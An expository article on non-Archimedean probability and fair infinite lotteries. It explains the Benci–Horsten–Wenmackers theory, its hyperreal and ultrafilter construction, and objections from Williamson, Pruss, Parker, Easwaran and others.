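# Non-Archimedean probability and fair infinite lotteries: the theory of Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers

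## Why ordinary probability cannot describe a fair infinite lottery

Non-Archimedean probability (NAP) is a theory in which every possible event has a probability above zero. Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Sylvia Wenmackers set it out in the 2013 paper *Non-Archimedean Probability*. Some of its probabilities are infinitesimal, meaning above zero but below 1/n for every natural number n. No real number fits that description, because the real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that any positive real number added to itself enough times exceeds 1 or any other bound. The theory takes its name from number systems that lack this property.

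The theory started from an imagined lottery whose tickets are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Exactly one ticket wins, and all have the same chance. Philosophers call it the de Finetti lottery, after the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, or God's lottery, after a version by Storrs McCall and D. M. Armstrong in which God picks the number. Nobody could run this lottery. It is an idealization, but so is a perfectly fair lottery with ninety tickets, as Wenmackers and Horsten point out in *Fair Infinite Lotteries* (2010), and the infinite version just takes the idealization further.

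In a fair infinite lottery, every ticket has the same probability p, but no real number can be p. If p is greater than zero, some natural number n is larger than 1/p, and any n tickets together have probability n × p, which is more than 1. For example, if p is one in a million, the total probability of a million and one tickets is already above 1. If p is zero, the probabilities of all the tickets add up to 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0, when they should add up to 1 because some ticket is certain to win.

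We can rule out a positive p using only the Archimedean property and the addition of finitely many probabilities. To rule out zero, we must also assume that probabilities add along an infinite list. De Finetti rejected this assumption, known as countable additivity.

### Kolmogorov's axioms and de Finetti's way out

Standard probability theory rests on axioms that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933. They start from a sample space, the set of all possible outcomes (here, all the ticket numbers), and treat certain subsets of it as events. Each event has a non-negative real number as its probability, and the whole sample space has probability 1. If two events cannot happen together, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. By the last axiom, continuity, if each event in an infinite sequence contains the one before, the probability of their union is the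 limit of their probabilities. Given the other axioms, continuity is equivalent to countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events still add up when the events form an infinite list.

A fair lottery with p = 0 violates continuity. The event "the winning number is at most n" has probability zero for every n, so the limit of these probabilities is zero, but the union of the events includes every ticket and therefore has probability one.

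Wenmackers recalls in her survey chapter *Infinitesimal Probabilities* that Kolmogorov himself called the restriction to models with countable additivity arbitrary. De Finetti attributed the axiom's success largely to mathematical convenience. He dropped it and kept additivity for finitely many events. Each ticket then has probability zero and all of them together have probability 1, without contradiction.

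Number theorists have long used something close to this. They take the share of a set among the first n numbers and find its limit as n grows. For example, the limit is 1/2 for the even numbers and 1/4 for the multiples of four. However, it is zero for the squares and the primes, just as it is for a single ticket, and some sets have no limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* gives the example of the numbers with an odd number of digits, whose share keeps moving between about a tenth and about nine tenths. A generalized limit can assign values to such sets, but its existence depends on the Axiom of Choice, the principle that one can pick a member from each of infinitely many sets without stating a rule.

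De Finetti's solution has other drawbacks. With countable additivity, the probabilities of the single tickets fix the probability of every set of tickets. Without it, one may have to specify uncountably many probabilities separately, and standard results such as the Strong Law of Large Numbers fail, according to the entry on infinity in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A Dutch book argument also supports countable additivity, the axiom de Finetti rejected, as Howson (2024) notes in *Beyond finite additivity*. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the person who takes it, that together guarantee a loss. Someone who gives every ticket probability zero should be willing to promise, free of charge, one euro if ticket 1 wins, one euro if ticket 2 wins, and so on. She would then owe one euro whichever ticket won. De Finetti could answer that his standard of coherence forbids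 only sure losses from finitely many bets.

### What zero probability costs

The zero probabilities cause three further problems, which Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018) describe in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, the philosophical companion to their mathematical article. Similar problems arise in Kolmogorov's theory when it spreads probability evenly over a continuum, such as the points on a dartboard.

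Suppose someone learns that the winning number is 1, 2 or 3. The probability that it is 1 should then be 1/3. The usual definition of conditional probability divides the probability that the number is 1 by the probability that it is 1, 2 or 3. Both are 0, so the result is 0/0, which is undefined.

Giving each ticket probability zero also distorts betting decisions. A ticket's expected value is its chance of winning times the prize, so it is zero for any finite prize. An agent who goes by expected value is therefore indifferent between holding one ticket, a million tickets or none. In a fair lottery over the real numbers, she is even indifferent between holding all the rational-numbered tickets and holding none.

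Probability zero also causes a problem once a ticket is drawn. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, multiplies a prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, and no factor can raise a prior of zero. A person who gave ticket 7 probability zero, and who now sees that 7 has won, cannot use the rule to come to believe it. Similarly, if a system of laws gives the actual course of history probability zero, nobody who relies on that system can update on the present state of the world.

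Benci and colleagues therefore start from four requirements, none of which Kolmogorov's axioms guarantee. Regularity means that every possible event, or non-empty set of outcomes, has a probability above zero. Totality means that every set of outcomes has a probability; Kolmogorov's theory has to leave some sets without one, even for a dart thrown at a line. Perfect additivity means that the probability of any union of mutually exclusive events, however many, is the sum of their probabilities, given a suitable definition of "sum" for the infinite case. Weak Laplacianism means that sample spaces of any size can have uniform distributions, as well as distributions with many other ratios between the outcomes' probabilities.

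Regularity implies that a proper part is always less probable than the whole, even when both are infinite. If A is a proper part of B, the probability of B is the probability of A plus that of the remainder, which regularity requires to be above zero. Perfect additivity has a longer history. The philosopher Brian Skyrms traced it to Zeno's paradox of measure, which rests on the idea that a thing with some size cannot consist of parts with no size. Wenmackers gives perfect additivity as her main reason for working on infinitesimal probabilities.

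### The dispute over regularity

David Lewis defended regularity in 1980 as a condition of reasonableness. If a person who updates her credences, or degrees of belief, by Bayes's rule starts with credence zero in things that are possible, she will "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". Lewis later took the same view of objective chances. A fair spinner has to stop at some exact angle, and he thought that people who give that angle zero chance are making a rounding error.

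In reply, Easwaran (2014) grants in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* that some real possibilities are less probable than every positive real number, but he sees no need to give them numbers of their own. He argues that the ratio definition of conditional probability is optional. Karl Popper, among others, took conditional probability as basic. On such an account, the probability that ticket 1 wins, given that ticket 1, 2 or 3 wins, can be 1/3 even though each ticket has probability zero. This also answers the worry about stubbornness, since a person can come to believe something she gave credence zero by learning something else she gave credence zero.

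Defenders of infinitesimals are in much the same position. If A has infinitesimal probability and the evidence B has an ordinary positive probability, the probability of A given B is at most an infinitesimal divided by an ordinary number, which is still infinitesimal. So only evidence that had infinitesimal probability can make A credible.

Easwaran objects more broadly that the argument for regularity commits a "numerical fallacy" by assuming that the probability value alone must represent every distinction in a person's state of mind. The usual representation contains sets as well as numbers, so one can count an event as more likely than another if it has a higher probability or if it contains the other as a proper subset. "Ticket 7 wins" then counts as more likely than the impossible event (the empty set), although both have probability zero. The same comparison can break ties between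 bets. For example, it can favour accepting a free ticket over declining it, because the ticket might win and the holder can't lose money.

The subset relation leaves some events unranked. For example, it does not rank "ticket 7 wins" against "ticket 8 or 9 wins", because neither event contains the other. Both have probability zero, though two tickets are surely better than one. Popper-style conditional probabilities can rank them, since given that 7, 8 or 9 wins, the chances are 1/3 and 2/3. Real numbers with some added structure can therefore do much of what is needed for learning and for comparisons like these. They cannot supply perfect additivity, because the tickets' zero probabilities still add up to zero instead of one, and this is the strongest argument for infinitesimals.

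### Numbers that are infinitely small

Georg Cantor's infinite numbers, the standard ones in set theory, cannot give each ticket a probability of "one over infinity" because they have no reciprocals. By Cantor's measure of size, there are also as many even numbers as natural numbers, which conflicts with the demand that a part be less probable than the whole.

In the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson showed how to extend the real numbers consistently with infinitesimals and infinite numbers. One way to build such a system of hyperreal numbers starts with infinite sequences of real numbers, which are added and multiplied term by term. A constant sequence such as (5, 5, 5, …) represents the real number 5. The sequence (1, 2, 3, …) eventually exceeds every constant sequence and stays above it, so it represents an infinite number. The sequence (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) eventually drops below every positive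 constant without reaching zero, so it represents an infinitesimal. Their product is (1, 1, 1, …), which represents 1, so the two numbers are reciprocals.

Not every sequence is so well behaved. Is (0, 1, 0, 1, …) equal to 0, equal to 1, or something else? An ultrafilter settles such cases. It is a rule that decides, for every set of positions in a sequence, whether that set counts as "almost all" positions:

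- Of any set and its complement, exactly one counts.
- If two sets count, their overlap counts as well.
- Any set that contains a counting set also counts.
- No finite set counts.

Two sequences name the same hyperreal number if they agree at almost all positions, and one number is smaller than another if its terms are smaller at almost all positions. The alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... equals 0 if the odd positions count as almost all, and 1 if the even positions do. Changing the first million terms of a sequence does not change the number it names. The resulting hyperreals obey the same laws of arithmetic as the real numbers. The Axiom of Choice guarantees that such ultrafilters exist, but mathematicians have proved that no one can give an explicit example.

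Every finite hyperreal is infinitely close to exactly one real number, called its standard part. The standard part of (2, 3/2, 4/3, 5/4, …) is 1, and the standard part of any infinitesimal is 0. Taking the standard part amounts to rounding, which makes Lewis's complaint about the spinner precise.

This scheme gives each lottery ticket a probability based on its share of the first n tickets. That share is 0 until n reaches the ticket's number and 1/n from then on. The initial zeros don't matter, because changing finitely many positions in a sequence doesn't change the number it names. The sequence of shares therefore names the reciprocal of the infinite number that (1, 2, 3, …) names. Wenmackers and Horsten call that infinite number α and interpret it as the numerosity of the natural numbers, a measure of size on which a part is always smaller than the whole. Each ticket then has probability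 1/α. Tickets 1, 2 and 3 together have probability 3/α, and the probability that ticket 1 wins, given that one of the three does, is exactly 1/3.

Others had used Robinson's numbers in probability before. In 1969, Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg gave every point on a dartboard an infinitesimal probability, but they treated only that case. Peter Loeb's 1975 theory works on non-standard sample spaces and uses infinitesimals only in intermediate steps towards real-valued results. Edward Nelson's 1987 theory keeps infinitesimals in the final answer, but its sample spaces are also non-standard. A lottery in his theory runs from 1 to some infinite whole number N and so has a last ticket, which the de Finetti lottery does not. *Fair Infinite Lotteries* uses the natural numbers themselves as its sample space, and NAP extends the approach to sample spaces of any size.

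De Finetti considered infinitesimal probabilities as early as 1936 and decided against them. In 1974 he conceded that one could call his zeros infinitesimals, but he thought it "a useless complication of language". That would be fair if hyperreals only renamed the zeros, but they also give the quotient 1/3, whereas zero divided by zero is undefined. Hyperreals alone still do not provide the sum that motivated the search. Adding the tickets' probabilities one at a time gives the partial sums 1/α, 2/α, 3/α and so on, which are all infinitesimal and have no least upper bound. The infinite sum therefore does not exist in the ordinary sense, so Benci and colleagues had to replace Kolmogorov's limit as well as his numbers.

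## How the theory assigns infinitesimal probabilities

To replace Kolmogorov's limit, Benci and colleagues start from finite samples. If the winning ticket is known to come from a given finite set, the probability that it is even is an ordinary fraction. The theory combines the fractions for larger and larger samples into one hyperreal number, which serves as the probability that the winner is even. Five axioms describe such probabilities, and an ultrafilter construction shows that functions satisfying the axioms exist.

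### The five axioms

Write Ω for the sample space and P(A) for the probability of an event A. In their 2018 paper, Benci and colleagues give these axioms:

- NAP0, domain and range: every subset of Ω is an event, and its probability belongs to an ordered field that contains the real numbers. An ordered field is a number system with the usual rules for adding, multiplying, dividing and comparing.
- NAP1, regularity: the empty set has probability 0, and every other event has a probability above 0.
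- NAP2, normalization: Ω has probability 1.
- NAP3, additivity: as in Kolmogorov's theory, the probabilities of two mutually exclusive events add up.
- NAP4, continuity: for every event A and every non-empty finite set λ of outcomes, the conditional probability P(A | λ) is a real number, and P(A) is the Λ-limit of these numbers.

The first four axioms already require infinitesimal probabilities in a fair infinite lottery, and also whenever Ω is uncountable, even if the outcomes are not equally likely. At most one outcome can have a probability above 1/2, at most two can have a probability above 1/3, and so on. If no outcome had an infinitesimal probability, we could list all the outcomes by going through these thresholds in turn, which is impossible when Ω is uncountable.

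These four axioms lack a rule linking the probability of an infinite event to the probabilities of its outcomes. NAP4 supplies one, and it resembles Kolmogorov's continuity axiom more than it seems to. Benci and colleagues prove that Kolmogorov's axiom is equivalent to the principle that, for any growing sequence of events whose union is Ω, P(A) is the ordinary limit of the probability of A given each event in the sequence. NAP4 also takes a limit of conditional probabilities, but it uses a different kind of limit and conditions on finite sets, which Kolmogorov's theory often cannot do because it gives them probability zero.

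The Λ-limit obeys three rules. Every function that assigns a real number to each finite sample has exactly one Λ-limit. If a function has the value c on every sample that includes some fixed sample, its Λ-limit is c. The Λ-limit of a sum or product of two functions is the sum or product of their Λ-limits.

On the samples {1, ..., n}, these rules match the arithmetic of sequences described earlier. The Λ-limits of n and 1/n are reciprocals, so the Λ-limit of 1/n is a nonzero infinitesimal. A function that keeps jumping between 0 and 1 has a Λ-limit of either 0 or 1, and the rules do not determine which.

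### Building a probability function

To build a NAP function, one first chooses the sample space and gives each outcome a positive real weight. In a fair lottery, all the weights are 1. On a finite sample λ, the probability of the event A is the total weight of the outcomes in both A and λ, divided by the total weight of the outcomes in λ.

The theory next uses a directed family Λ of finite samples. "Directed" means that for any two samples in the family, some sample in the family includes both, and that every outcome belongs to at least one sample. The sets {1, ..., n} form such a family for the natural numbers. For any sample space, the set of all its finite subsets is such a family.

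Then one chooses an ultrafilter, which here determines which collections of samples, rather than which sets of positions in a sequence, count as "almost all". The ultrafilter must be fine, meaning that for each outcome, the samples that include it count as almost all. Fineness guarantees regularity, because each outcome has a positive probability on every sample that includes it, hence on almost all samples, and so its final probability is also positive.

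Finally, as with sequences, two functions on the samples represent the same hyperreal number if they agree on almost all samples. The Λ-limit of a function is the number it represents, and P takes its values in the field of these numbers. Benci and colleagues prove that any sample space, weights and fine ultrafilter chosen in this way yield a function that satisfies all five axioms.

Perfect additivity follows from the finite case. Suppose an event A splits into any number of mutually exclusive parts. A finite sample contains outcomes from only finitely many of the parts, so within the sample the probabilities of the parts add up to that of A. This holds on every sample and therefore in the Λ-limit. The theory defines an infinite sum as the Λ-limit of the finite sums over the samples. In the fair lottery on the natural numbers, the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., with a 1 for every ticket, is α, because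 the sum over {1, ..., n} is n. All the tickets together therefore have probability α × 1/α = 1.

The new sum can differ from the ordinary one even when both exist. The series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... ordinarily adds up to 1, but its first n terms add up to 1 − 1/2^n, so the new sum is 1 − 1/2^α. Benci and colleagues note that if a lottery gives ticket n a weight of 1/2^n, each ticket's probability must therefore exceed its weight by the same tiny proportion for the total to be exactly 1.

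NAP4 also restricts how unequal the probabilities of two single outcomes can be. For any two outcomes a and b, the probability of a, given that a or b occurs, must be a real number r, and regularity puts r strictly between 0 and 1. The ratio of a's probability to b's is then r/(1 − r), a positive real number, so no outcome can be infinitely less probable than another. Brickhill and Horsten (2016), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, give an example from Arthur Pedersen that violates this condition. Ticket 0 has an infinitesimal probability, and tickets 1, 2, 3, … share the rest in the proportions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. The example is coherent, total and regular, but no NAP function on those tickets can represent it, because weak Laplacianism rules out an infinite ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes.

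### The lottery on the natural numbers

With the samples {1, ..., n}, each ticket of the fair lottery has probability 1/α. The first n tickets include n/2 even numbers if n is even and (n − 1)/2 if n is odd. The probability of an even winner is therefore 1/2 if the ultrafilter contains the set of even n, and 1/2 − 1/(2α) if it contains the set of odd n. In the second case, the probability of an odd winner is 1/2 + 1/(2α). Wenmackers and Horsten trace this advantage to 1 coming before 2, which keeps the odd numbers level or one ticket ahead in every sample. That one ticket accounts for the difference of 1/α between the two probabilities.

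Restricting the samples to the sets {1, ..., 2m} gives the even numbers probability exactly 1/2, because each sample contains as many even numbers as odd ones. Restricting them instead to the sets {1, ..., m!}, where m! is the product of all the numbers from 1 to m, gives the multiples of k probability exactly 1/k for every positive whole number k. Once m is at least k, m! is divisible by k, so exactly one ticket in k is a multiple of k. For example, 4! is 24, and the first 24 tickets include 12 multiples of 2, 8 of 3 and 6 of 4.

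In a fair lottery, these calculations amount to counting. The numerosity of a set is the Λ-limit of the number of its elements in each sample, and the probability of an event is its numerosity divided by that of the sample space. Benci and colleagues point out that this extends Laplace's classical definition of probability, the number of favourable cases divided by the total number of cases, to infinite sets. The table shows this calculation for the samples {1, ..., m!}.

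| The winner is | Numerosity | Probability | Ordinary limit of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1/α | 0 |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 3 | 3/α | 0 |
| a square | √α, rounded down | about 1/√α | 0 |
| a multiple of k | α/k | 1/k | 1/k |
| 1 or an even number | α/2 + 1 | 1/2 + 1/α | 1/2 |
| any ticket but 7 | α − 1 | 1 − 1/α | 1 |

In NAP, the winning ticket is infinitely more likely to be a perfect square than to be ticket 7, though the probability of a square is still infinitesimal. The table also shows why no choice of samples can make every probability equal to the ordinary limit. Adding ticket 1 to the even numbers must raise the NAP probability, but it leaves the limit at 1/2.

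Rounding every probability to its standard part gives a real-valued function defined on all sets of tickets. It is finitely additive, gives each ticket probability zero and agrees with the ordinary limit wherever that exists, so it is a probability of the kind de Finetti proposed. Benci and colleagues regard his approach as equally valid but prefer their own. On their account, his ticket probabilities sum to 0 rather than 1 because rounding removes an infinitesimal 1/α from each of the α tickets, which amounts to 1 in total.

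Rounding also connects NAP with Popper functions, which are real-valued and take conditional probability as basic. Brickhill and Horsten proved that every NAP function is infinitely close to a finitely additive Popper function, and that every finitely additive Popper function is infinitely close to a NAP function, though possibly one on a different sample space. The two theories can therefore represent the same probabilities up to infinitesimal differences, which allow NAP to compare events more finely.

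### Infinite sequences of coin tosses

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once for every natural number. Each outcome is an infinite sequence of heads and tails, and there are uncountably many such sequences. The standard theory gives each sequence probability zero. It gives probability 2^−n to any event that fixes the results of n particular tosses, so the event of heads on the first toss and tails on the fifth has probability 1/4.

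Benci and colleagues give every sequence the same weight and choose the samples so that any particular results on n tosses have a probability of exactly 2^−n. To form a sample, they pick a number N and finitely many infinite sequences, then put every possible string of N results in front of each sequence. With N = 2 and a single sequence, the sample has four members, which begin with heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails and then continue identically. Half of them have heads on the first toss, and a quarter have heads on both of the first two. Once N is large enough to cover the n tosses in question, a fraction 2^−n of the members have the required results, so the Λ-limit is exactly 2^−n.

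Each infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has a probability of 1 divided by the numerosity of the sample space. An all-heads sequence therefore has the same probability as any irregular sequence. This probability is infinitesimal because it is positive but less than 2^−n for every natural number n. Timothy Williamson's best-known objection to infinitesimal probabilities concerns the all-heads sequence.

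Benci, Bottazzi and Di Nasso proved in *Some applications of numerosities in measure theory* (2015) that the numerosities can be chosen so that the standard part of the probability equals the standard probability for every event that has one. For example, the standard theory gives probability 1 to the event that the proportion of heads approaches 1/2. With their numerosities, the probability of this event is infinitely close to 1 but below it, because the coin could land heads every time.

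Such exact agreement is not always possible. In a fair lottery on the real numbers, one might want the probability of an interval to be proportional to its length. The probability that the winner lies between 0 and 1, given that it lies between 0 and √2, would then be 1/√2. But on every finite sample this probability is a ratio of two whole numbers, so it never equals the irrational number 1/√2. Since functions that always differ have different Λ-limits, the resulting probability can at best be infinitely close to 1/√2.

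### How much the ultrafilter matters

In *Fair Infinite Lotteries*, Wenmackers and Horsten wrote that a different ultrafilter would change the probabilities only by infinitesimal amounts. This is true of every set whose share of the first n tickets has an ordinary limit, such as the even numbers, but false of many other sets.

The numbers with an odd number of binary digits are 1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31, and in general 4^k to 2·4^k − 1 for k = 0, 1, 2, .... Their share of the first n tickets is exactly 1/3 when n is 3, 15, 63, ... and slightly above 2/3 when n is 7, 31, 127, .... The set therefore has probability 1/3 under an ultrafilter for which 3, 15, 63, ... are almost all values of n, and 2/3 + 1/(3α) under one for which 7, 31, 127, ... are almost all values. Other ultrafilters give values in between.

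In 2014 Philip Kremer showed that the range can be much wider. As Benci and colleagues report his result, there is a set whose probability can have any rational number between 0 and 1 as its standard part, depending on the ultrafilter. The set of numbers from 2! up to 3! − 1, from 4! up to 5! − 1, from 6! up to 7! − 1 and so on shows how a probability can vary so much. Each block is so much longer than everything before it that the set's share of the first n tickets keeps rising towards 1 and falling back towards 0. Even the samples {1, ..., m!}, which work well for multiples of k, do not determine this set's probability, because its share of them is close to 1 when m is large and odd, and close to 0 when m is large and even.

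Benci and colleagues reply that Kolmogorov's theory also involves an arbitrary choice. On an uncountable sample space, someone has to decide which sets count as events, and no experiment can settle that either. The analogy is limited, because a set that Kolmogorov's theory excludes has no probability, while a single NAP function gives every such set a definite value that reflects nothing in the lottery. Easwaran makes the related criticism that real-valued probabilities leave out some of the structure of the events, whereas hyperreal ones add structure arbitrarily.

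Their better answer is to use the whole family of NAP functions that fit a description, such as "a fair lottery on the natural numbers", and to rely only on what all its members agree on. With samples of the form {1, ..., n}, all members agree that ticket 7 is less likely to win than the pair 8 and 9. They also agree that a number with an odd number of binary digits is more likely to win than a multiple of 4, since the first probability is never below 1/3 and the second is always infinitely close to 1/4. Some members give the odd numbers a higher probability than the even numbers and the rest give them the same probability, so Benci and colleagues consider it reasonable to prefer a bet on the odd numbers. Where members disagree, the spread of their values shows how much the description leaves undetermined. Alexander Pruss argues that nothing could justify one infinitesimal value over another,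 but *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes* (2020) quotes a passage in which he concedes that a family of functions may avoid this problem.

The drawback of this answer is that a family no longer gives every event a single probability or ranks every pair of events. The answer also depends on the choice of samples. Suppose the nth sample contains tickets 1 to n together with the first n² even numbers. These samples form a directed family, and all the tickets still have the same infinitesimal probability. But even numbers make up nearly all of every large sample, so the probability of an even winner is infinitely close to 1. The samples {1, ..., n} are a natural choice when the tickets have a natural order, but giving every ticket the same chance does not alone require them.

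### Why the range depends on the sample space

Alan Hájek raised a different difficulty, which Pruss turned into a formal proof in 2013. For any set of numbers used as probability values, no matter how many infinitesimals it includes, some sample space is too large to have a regular probability function with those values.

Regularity requires an event to have a higher probability than any of its proper parts. Suppose a sample space has more outcomes than there are available probability values, and arrange the outcomes in a (possibly transfinite) sequence. For each outcome, consider the event that the result comes before it in the sequence. Each of these events is a proper part of all the later ones, so they all need different probabilities, but there are too few values.

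Benci and colleagues accept the proof but deny that it affects NAP, because NAP does not fix the values in advance. It builds its hyperreal numbers from functions on finite subsets of the sample space, so a larger sample space can have a larger set of values. They also show that if there is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists, then one hyperreal field contains the values of every NAP function on a sample space below that size. This gives a common scale for all of applied mathematics, but by the argument of Hájek and Pruss, no single field could cover every possible sample space.

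## Objections from symmetry, size, learning and arbitrariness

Benci and colleagues also use NAP's dependence on the sample space to answer Williamson's 2007 objection about a coin that always lands heads.

### Heads forever, with and without the first toss

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second without end. Let H1 be the event that every toss lands heads, and H2 the event that every toss from the second onwards does. H1 occurs exactly when the first toss lands heads and H2 occurs. The tosses are independent, so the probability of H1 is half that of H2. Williamson argues that the two events should also have the same probability because they are physically alike: each is an endless run of heads at one-second intervals, and H2 merely begins a second later. Zero is the only real or hyperreal number equal to half of itself, so an endless run of heads would have probability zero even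 though it is possible, contrary to regularity.

Benci and colleagues accept that H1 is half as probable as H2 but deny that the two are equally probable. In their model, an outcome is a complete sequence beginning with the first toss. H1 contains one such sequence and H2 contains two, because the first toss can land either way. Someone who starts counting at the second toss can use the same sample space to model the shorter run. H2 then contains one sequence and has the probability that H1 had in the first model. They argue that Williamson takes one probability from each model and equates them as if they came from the same model.

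Parker (2019), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, denies that Williamson confuses two models. Williamson's equation is the premise that any accurate model gives the same probability to events with all the same physical qualities. Parker derives this premise from two assumptions: the laws of nature are the same at all times and places, and the chance of an event depends only on those laws and on local circumstances. If both hold, starting a second later cannot double the chance of an endless run of heads. Williamson compares physical events, not the sets that represent them, so it doesn't matter that, as Howson pointed out, one set contains a single sequence and the other a pair. A defender of regularity therefore has to reject one of the two assumptions, and Thomas Hofweber, who defends infinitesimal chances, rejects the second.

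A similar argument about a circle does not require endless time. We mark a point p0 on the circle, then go around in steps of one radian, marking the point we reach at each step. The circumference is 2π radians and π is irrational, so we never return to a marked point. Rotating the circle by one radian moves every marked point to the next one, so the full set of marked points becomes the set without p0. For a perfectly symmetric spinner, the two sets should be equally probable. But the full set consists of p0 and the set without it, so p0 must have probability zero.

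Parker points out that the circle argument uses one probability function and one way of matching events to sets, so Benci and colleagues are wrong to say that their diagnosis of the coin argument carries over to it. The circle argument's only extra assumption is that a perfectly symmetric spinner is possible. Parker concedes that no known physical principle guarantees this, and that real spinners might deviate from symmetry by infinitesimal amounts that no experiment could detect. Benci and colleagues can hardly object on these grounds, since they want a theory for every conceivable chance process, and a symmetric spinner is at least as conceivable as a fair infinite lottery.

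Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, question the description of the coin tosses instead. The two runs look alike only if the natural numbers index the tosses, because only then does removing the first toss leave a sequence of the same form. If the number of tosses is some infinite whole number N, the probability that they all land heads is 2^−N, and the probability that all those after the first land heads is 2^−(N−1). The two runs then differ in length, so there is no reason to expect equal probabilities. However, such a sequence has a last toss, unlike Williamson's, and NAP was meant for sample spaces like his.

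NAP must give up any symmetry that can carry a set of outcomes onto a proper part of itself, because regularity gives the part a lower probability. Examples are delaying an endless series of tosses and rotating a circle by one radian. Rotations by a rational fraction of a full turn don't cause this problem, since enough repetitions return every point to its start. Bottazzi and Katz prove that models of the spinner with an infinite whole number of equally likely points cannot preserve all rotations, but that some preserve all the rational ones. NAP can also preserve the rational rotations if its samples consist of the corners of regular polygons and the ultrafilter favours polygons with ever more corners.

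Benci and colleagues concede these losses at the end of their paper. They accept them in exchange for a fine-grained probability, and recommend the classical theory where symmetry matters more. This is a reasonable way to choose a mathematical tool, but it is less satisfactory for objective chance, because the chances of a given spinner either are regular or are not. The symmetry arguments therefore make it hard to maintain that every chance must be regular, though they do not show that NAP is incoherent. Popper functions do not easily avoid the problem. In a passage that Bottazzi and Katz quote, Pruss finds that they too must break some symmetries, and he takes this as a reason to stay with classical probability.

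### More tickets, better odds

In 2014 Pruss argued that infinitesimals are too small for a fair infinite lottery. His argument uses the hypernatural numbers, which are the hyperreals represented by sequences of natural numbers. Both α and M, the square root of α rounded down, are hypernatural numbers. M is infinite but far smaller than α.

A fair lottery with m tickets gives each ticket probability 1/m, so a fair lottery on the hypernatural numbers from 1 to M should give each ticket probability 1/M. Because M is infinite, the tickets include every natural number and many infinite numbers as well. This lottery therefore has more tickets than the de Finetti lottery, yet it gives ticket 7 a higher probability, 1/M instead of 1/α. Replacing 1/α with a larger infinitesimal would not help, because for every infinitesimal ε some infinite hypernatural number is smaller than 1/ε.

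Benci and colleagues reply that the two probabilities come from different theories, and that the value 1/M belongs to an internal one. A set is internal if a sequence of ordinary sets represents it, much as a sequence of real numbers represents a hyperreal. The set {1, ..., M} is internal because the sets {1, ..., m} represent it as m runs through the terms of M's sequence. By Robinson's transfer principle, any first-order statement true of all ordinary sets is also true of all internal sets, which is why 1/m becomes 1/M.

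All other sets are external, including the set of natural numbers. Every non-empty set of natural numbers with an upper bound has a largest member, and by transfer the same is true of internal sets of hypernatural numbers. Among the hypernaturals, the natural numbers have M as an upper bound but no largest member. An internal theory therefore gives no probability to the event that a natural number wins, and it cannot be used to compare the two lotteries.

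NAP is an external theory and gives every subset a probability, so it can compare the lottery on the natural numbers with the enlarged lottery on {1, ..., M}. To do so, one repeats NAP's construction with finite samples from {1, ..., M}, which requires a new field of hyperreals. In the enlarged lottery, a natural number wins with some probability p below 1. If the new ultrafilter treats the natural numbers as the old one did, ticket 7 has probability 1/α given that a natural number wins. Its overall probability is therefore p/α, which is less than 1/α. Within NAP, adding tickets lowers each ticket's chance, so Pruss's argument fails. Easwaran drew a similar lesson from a version with coin tosses, that one should not compare probabilities on standard sample spaces with probabilities on non-standard ones.

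Pruss also made a simpler comparison that is harder to dismiss. In a biased lottery where ticket n has probability 2^−n, every ticket has an infinitely better chance than in the fair lottery, so it is puzzling that both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Benci and colleagues answer that the two totals use different kinds of sum. But in NAP's version of the biased lottery, both totals use the same kind of sum, and every ticket still has an infinitely better chance than in the fair one.

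Finite samples show how this happens. Among the first thousand tickets, the biased lottery gives better chances to tickets 1 to 9 and the fair lottery to the other 991. Among the first million, the biased lottery gives better chances to tickets 1 to 19. As the sample grows, each ticket eventually has a better chance under the biased lottery, and in the limit all of them do. The result is consistent, but it causes trouble for anyone who has to guess which lottery produced a given number.

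### Near-certainty whatever the number

Pruss turned that guess into an objection in 2012, adapting an example that Lester Dubins had sent to de Finetti. A fair coin toss determines how a number is drawn. If the coin lands heads, each number n has chance 2^−n of being drawn, for instance by tossing another coin until it lands tails and counting the tosses. If the first coin lands tails, the number comes from the fair infinite lottery. An observer learns the number but not how the first coin landed.

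By Bayes's rule, the probability of heads given the number n is

(1/2 × 2^−n) / (1/2 × 2^−n + 1/2 × 1/α) = α/(α + 2^n).

For the number 20 this is α/(α + 1,048,576), which is infinitely close to 1. The same holds for every other natural number, because 2^n is finite and α is infinite. The observer begins with a probability of 1/2 for heads and knows that whichever number she hears will make her almost certain of heads. Yet the coin lands tails half the time. A bookmaker could sell her a bet that pays one euro on tails for 50 cents, then buy it back for one cent after she hears the number. She would lose 49 cents in every case.

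Howson replies that this result requires conditionalisation, the policy of revising one's beliefs by Bayes's rule, as well as infinitesimals. Someone who foresees that the rule will make her almost certain of heads, but still gives heads probability 1/2, has in effect rejected the rule for this case. Howson is not persuaded by the bookmaker argument either, because arranging the later trades in advance would require a separate bet for each possible number, and de Finetti's standard of coherence does not cover infinitely many bets.

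A strategy of de Finetti's supports Howson. The observer guesses heads if the number is at most 10, and tails otherwise. She is wrong if the first method produces a number above 10, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/1024, or if the lottery produces a number up to 10, which has an infinitesimal probability. Her chance of being right is therefore about 99.95 per cent. Any higher threshold gives her a better chance, so no threshold is best. If she conditionalises, she guesses heads every time and is right only half the time, so by her own initial probabilities conditionalisation is a bad rule to follow here.

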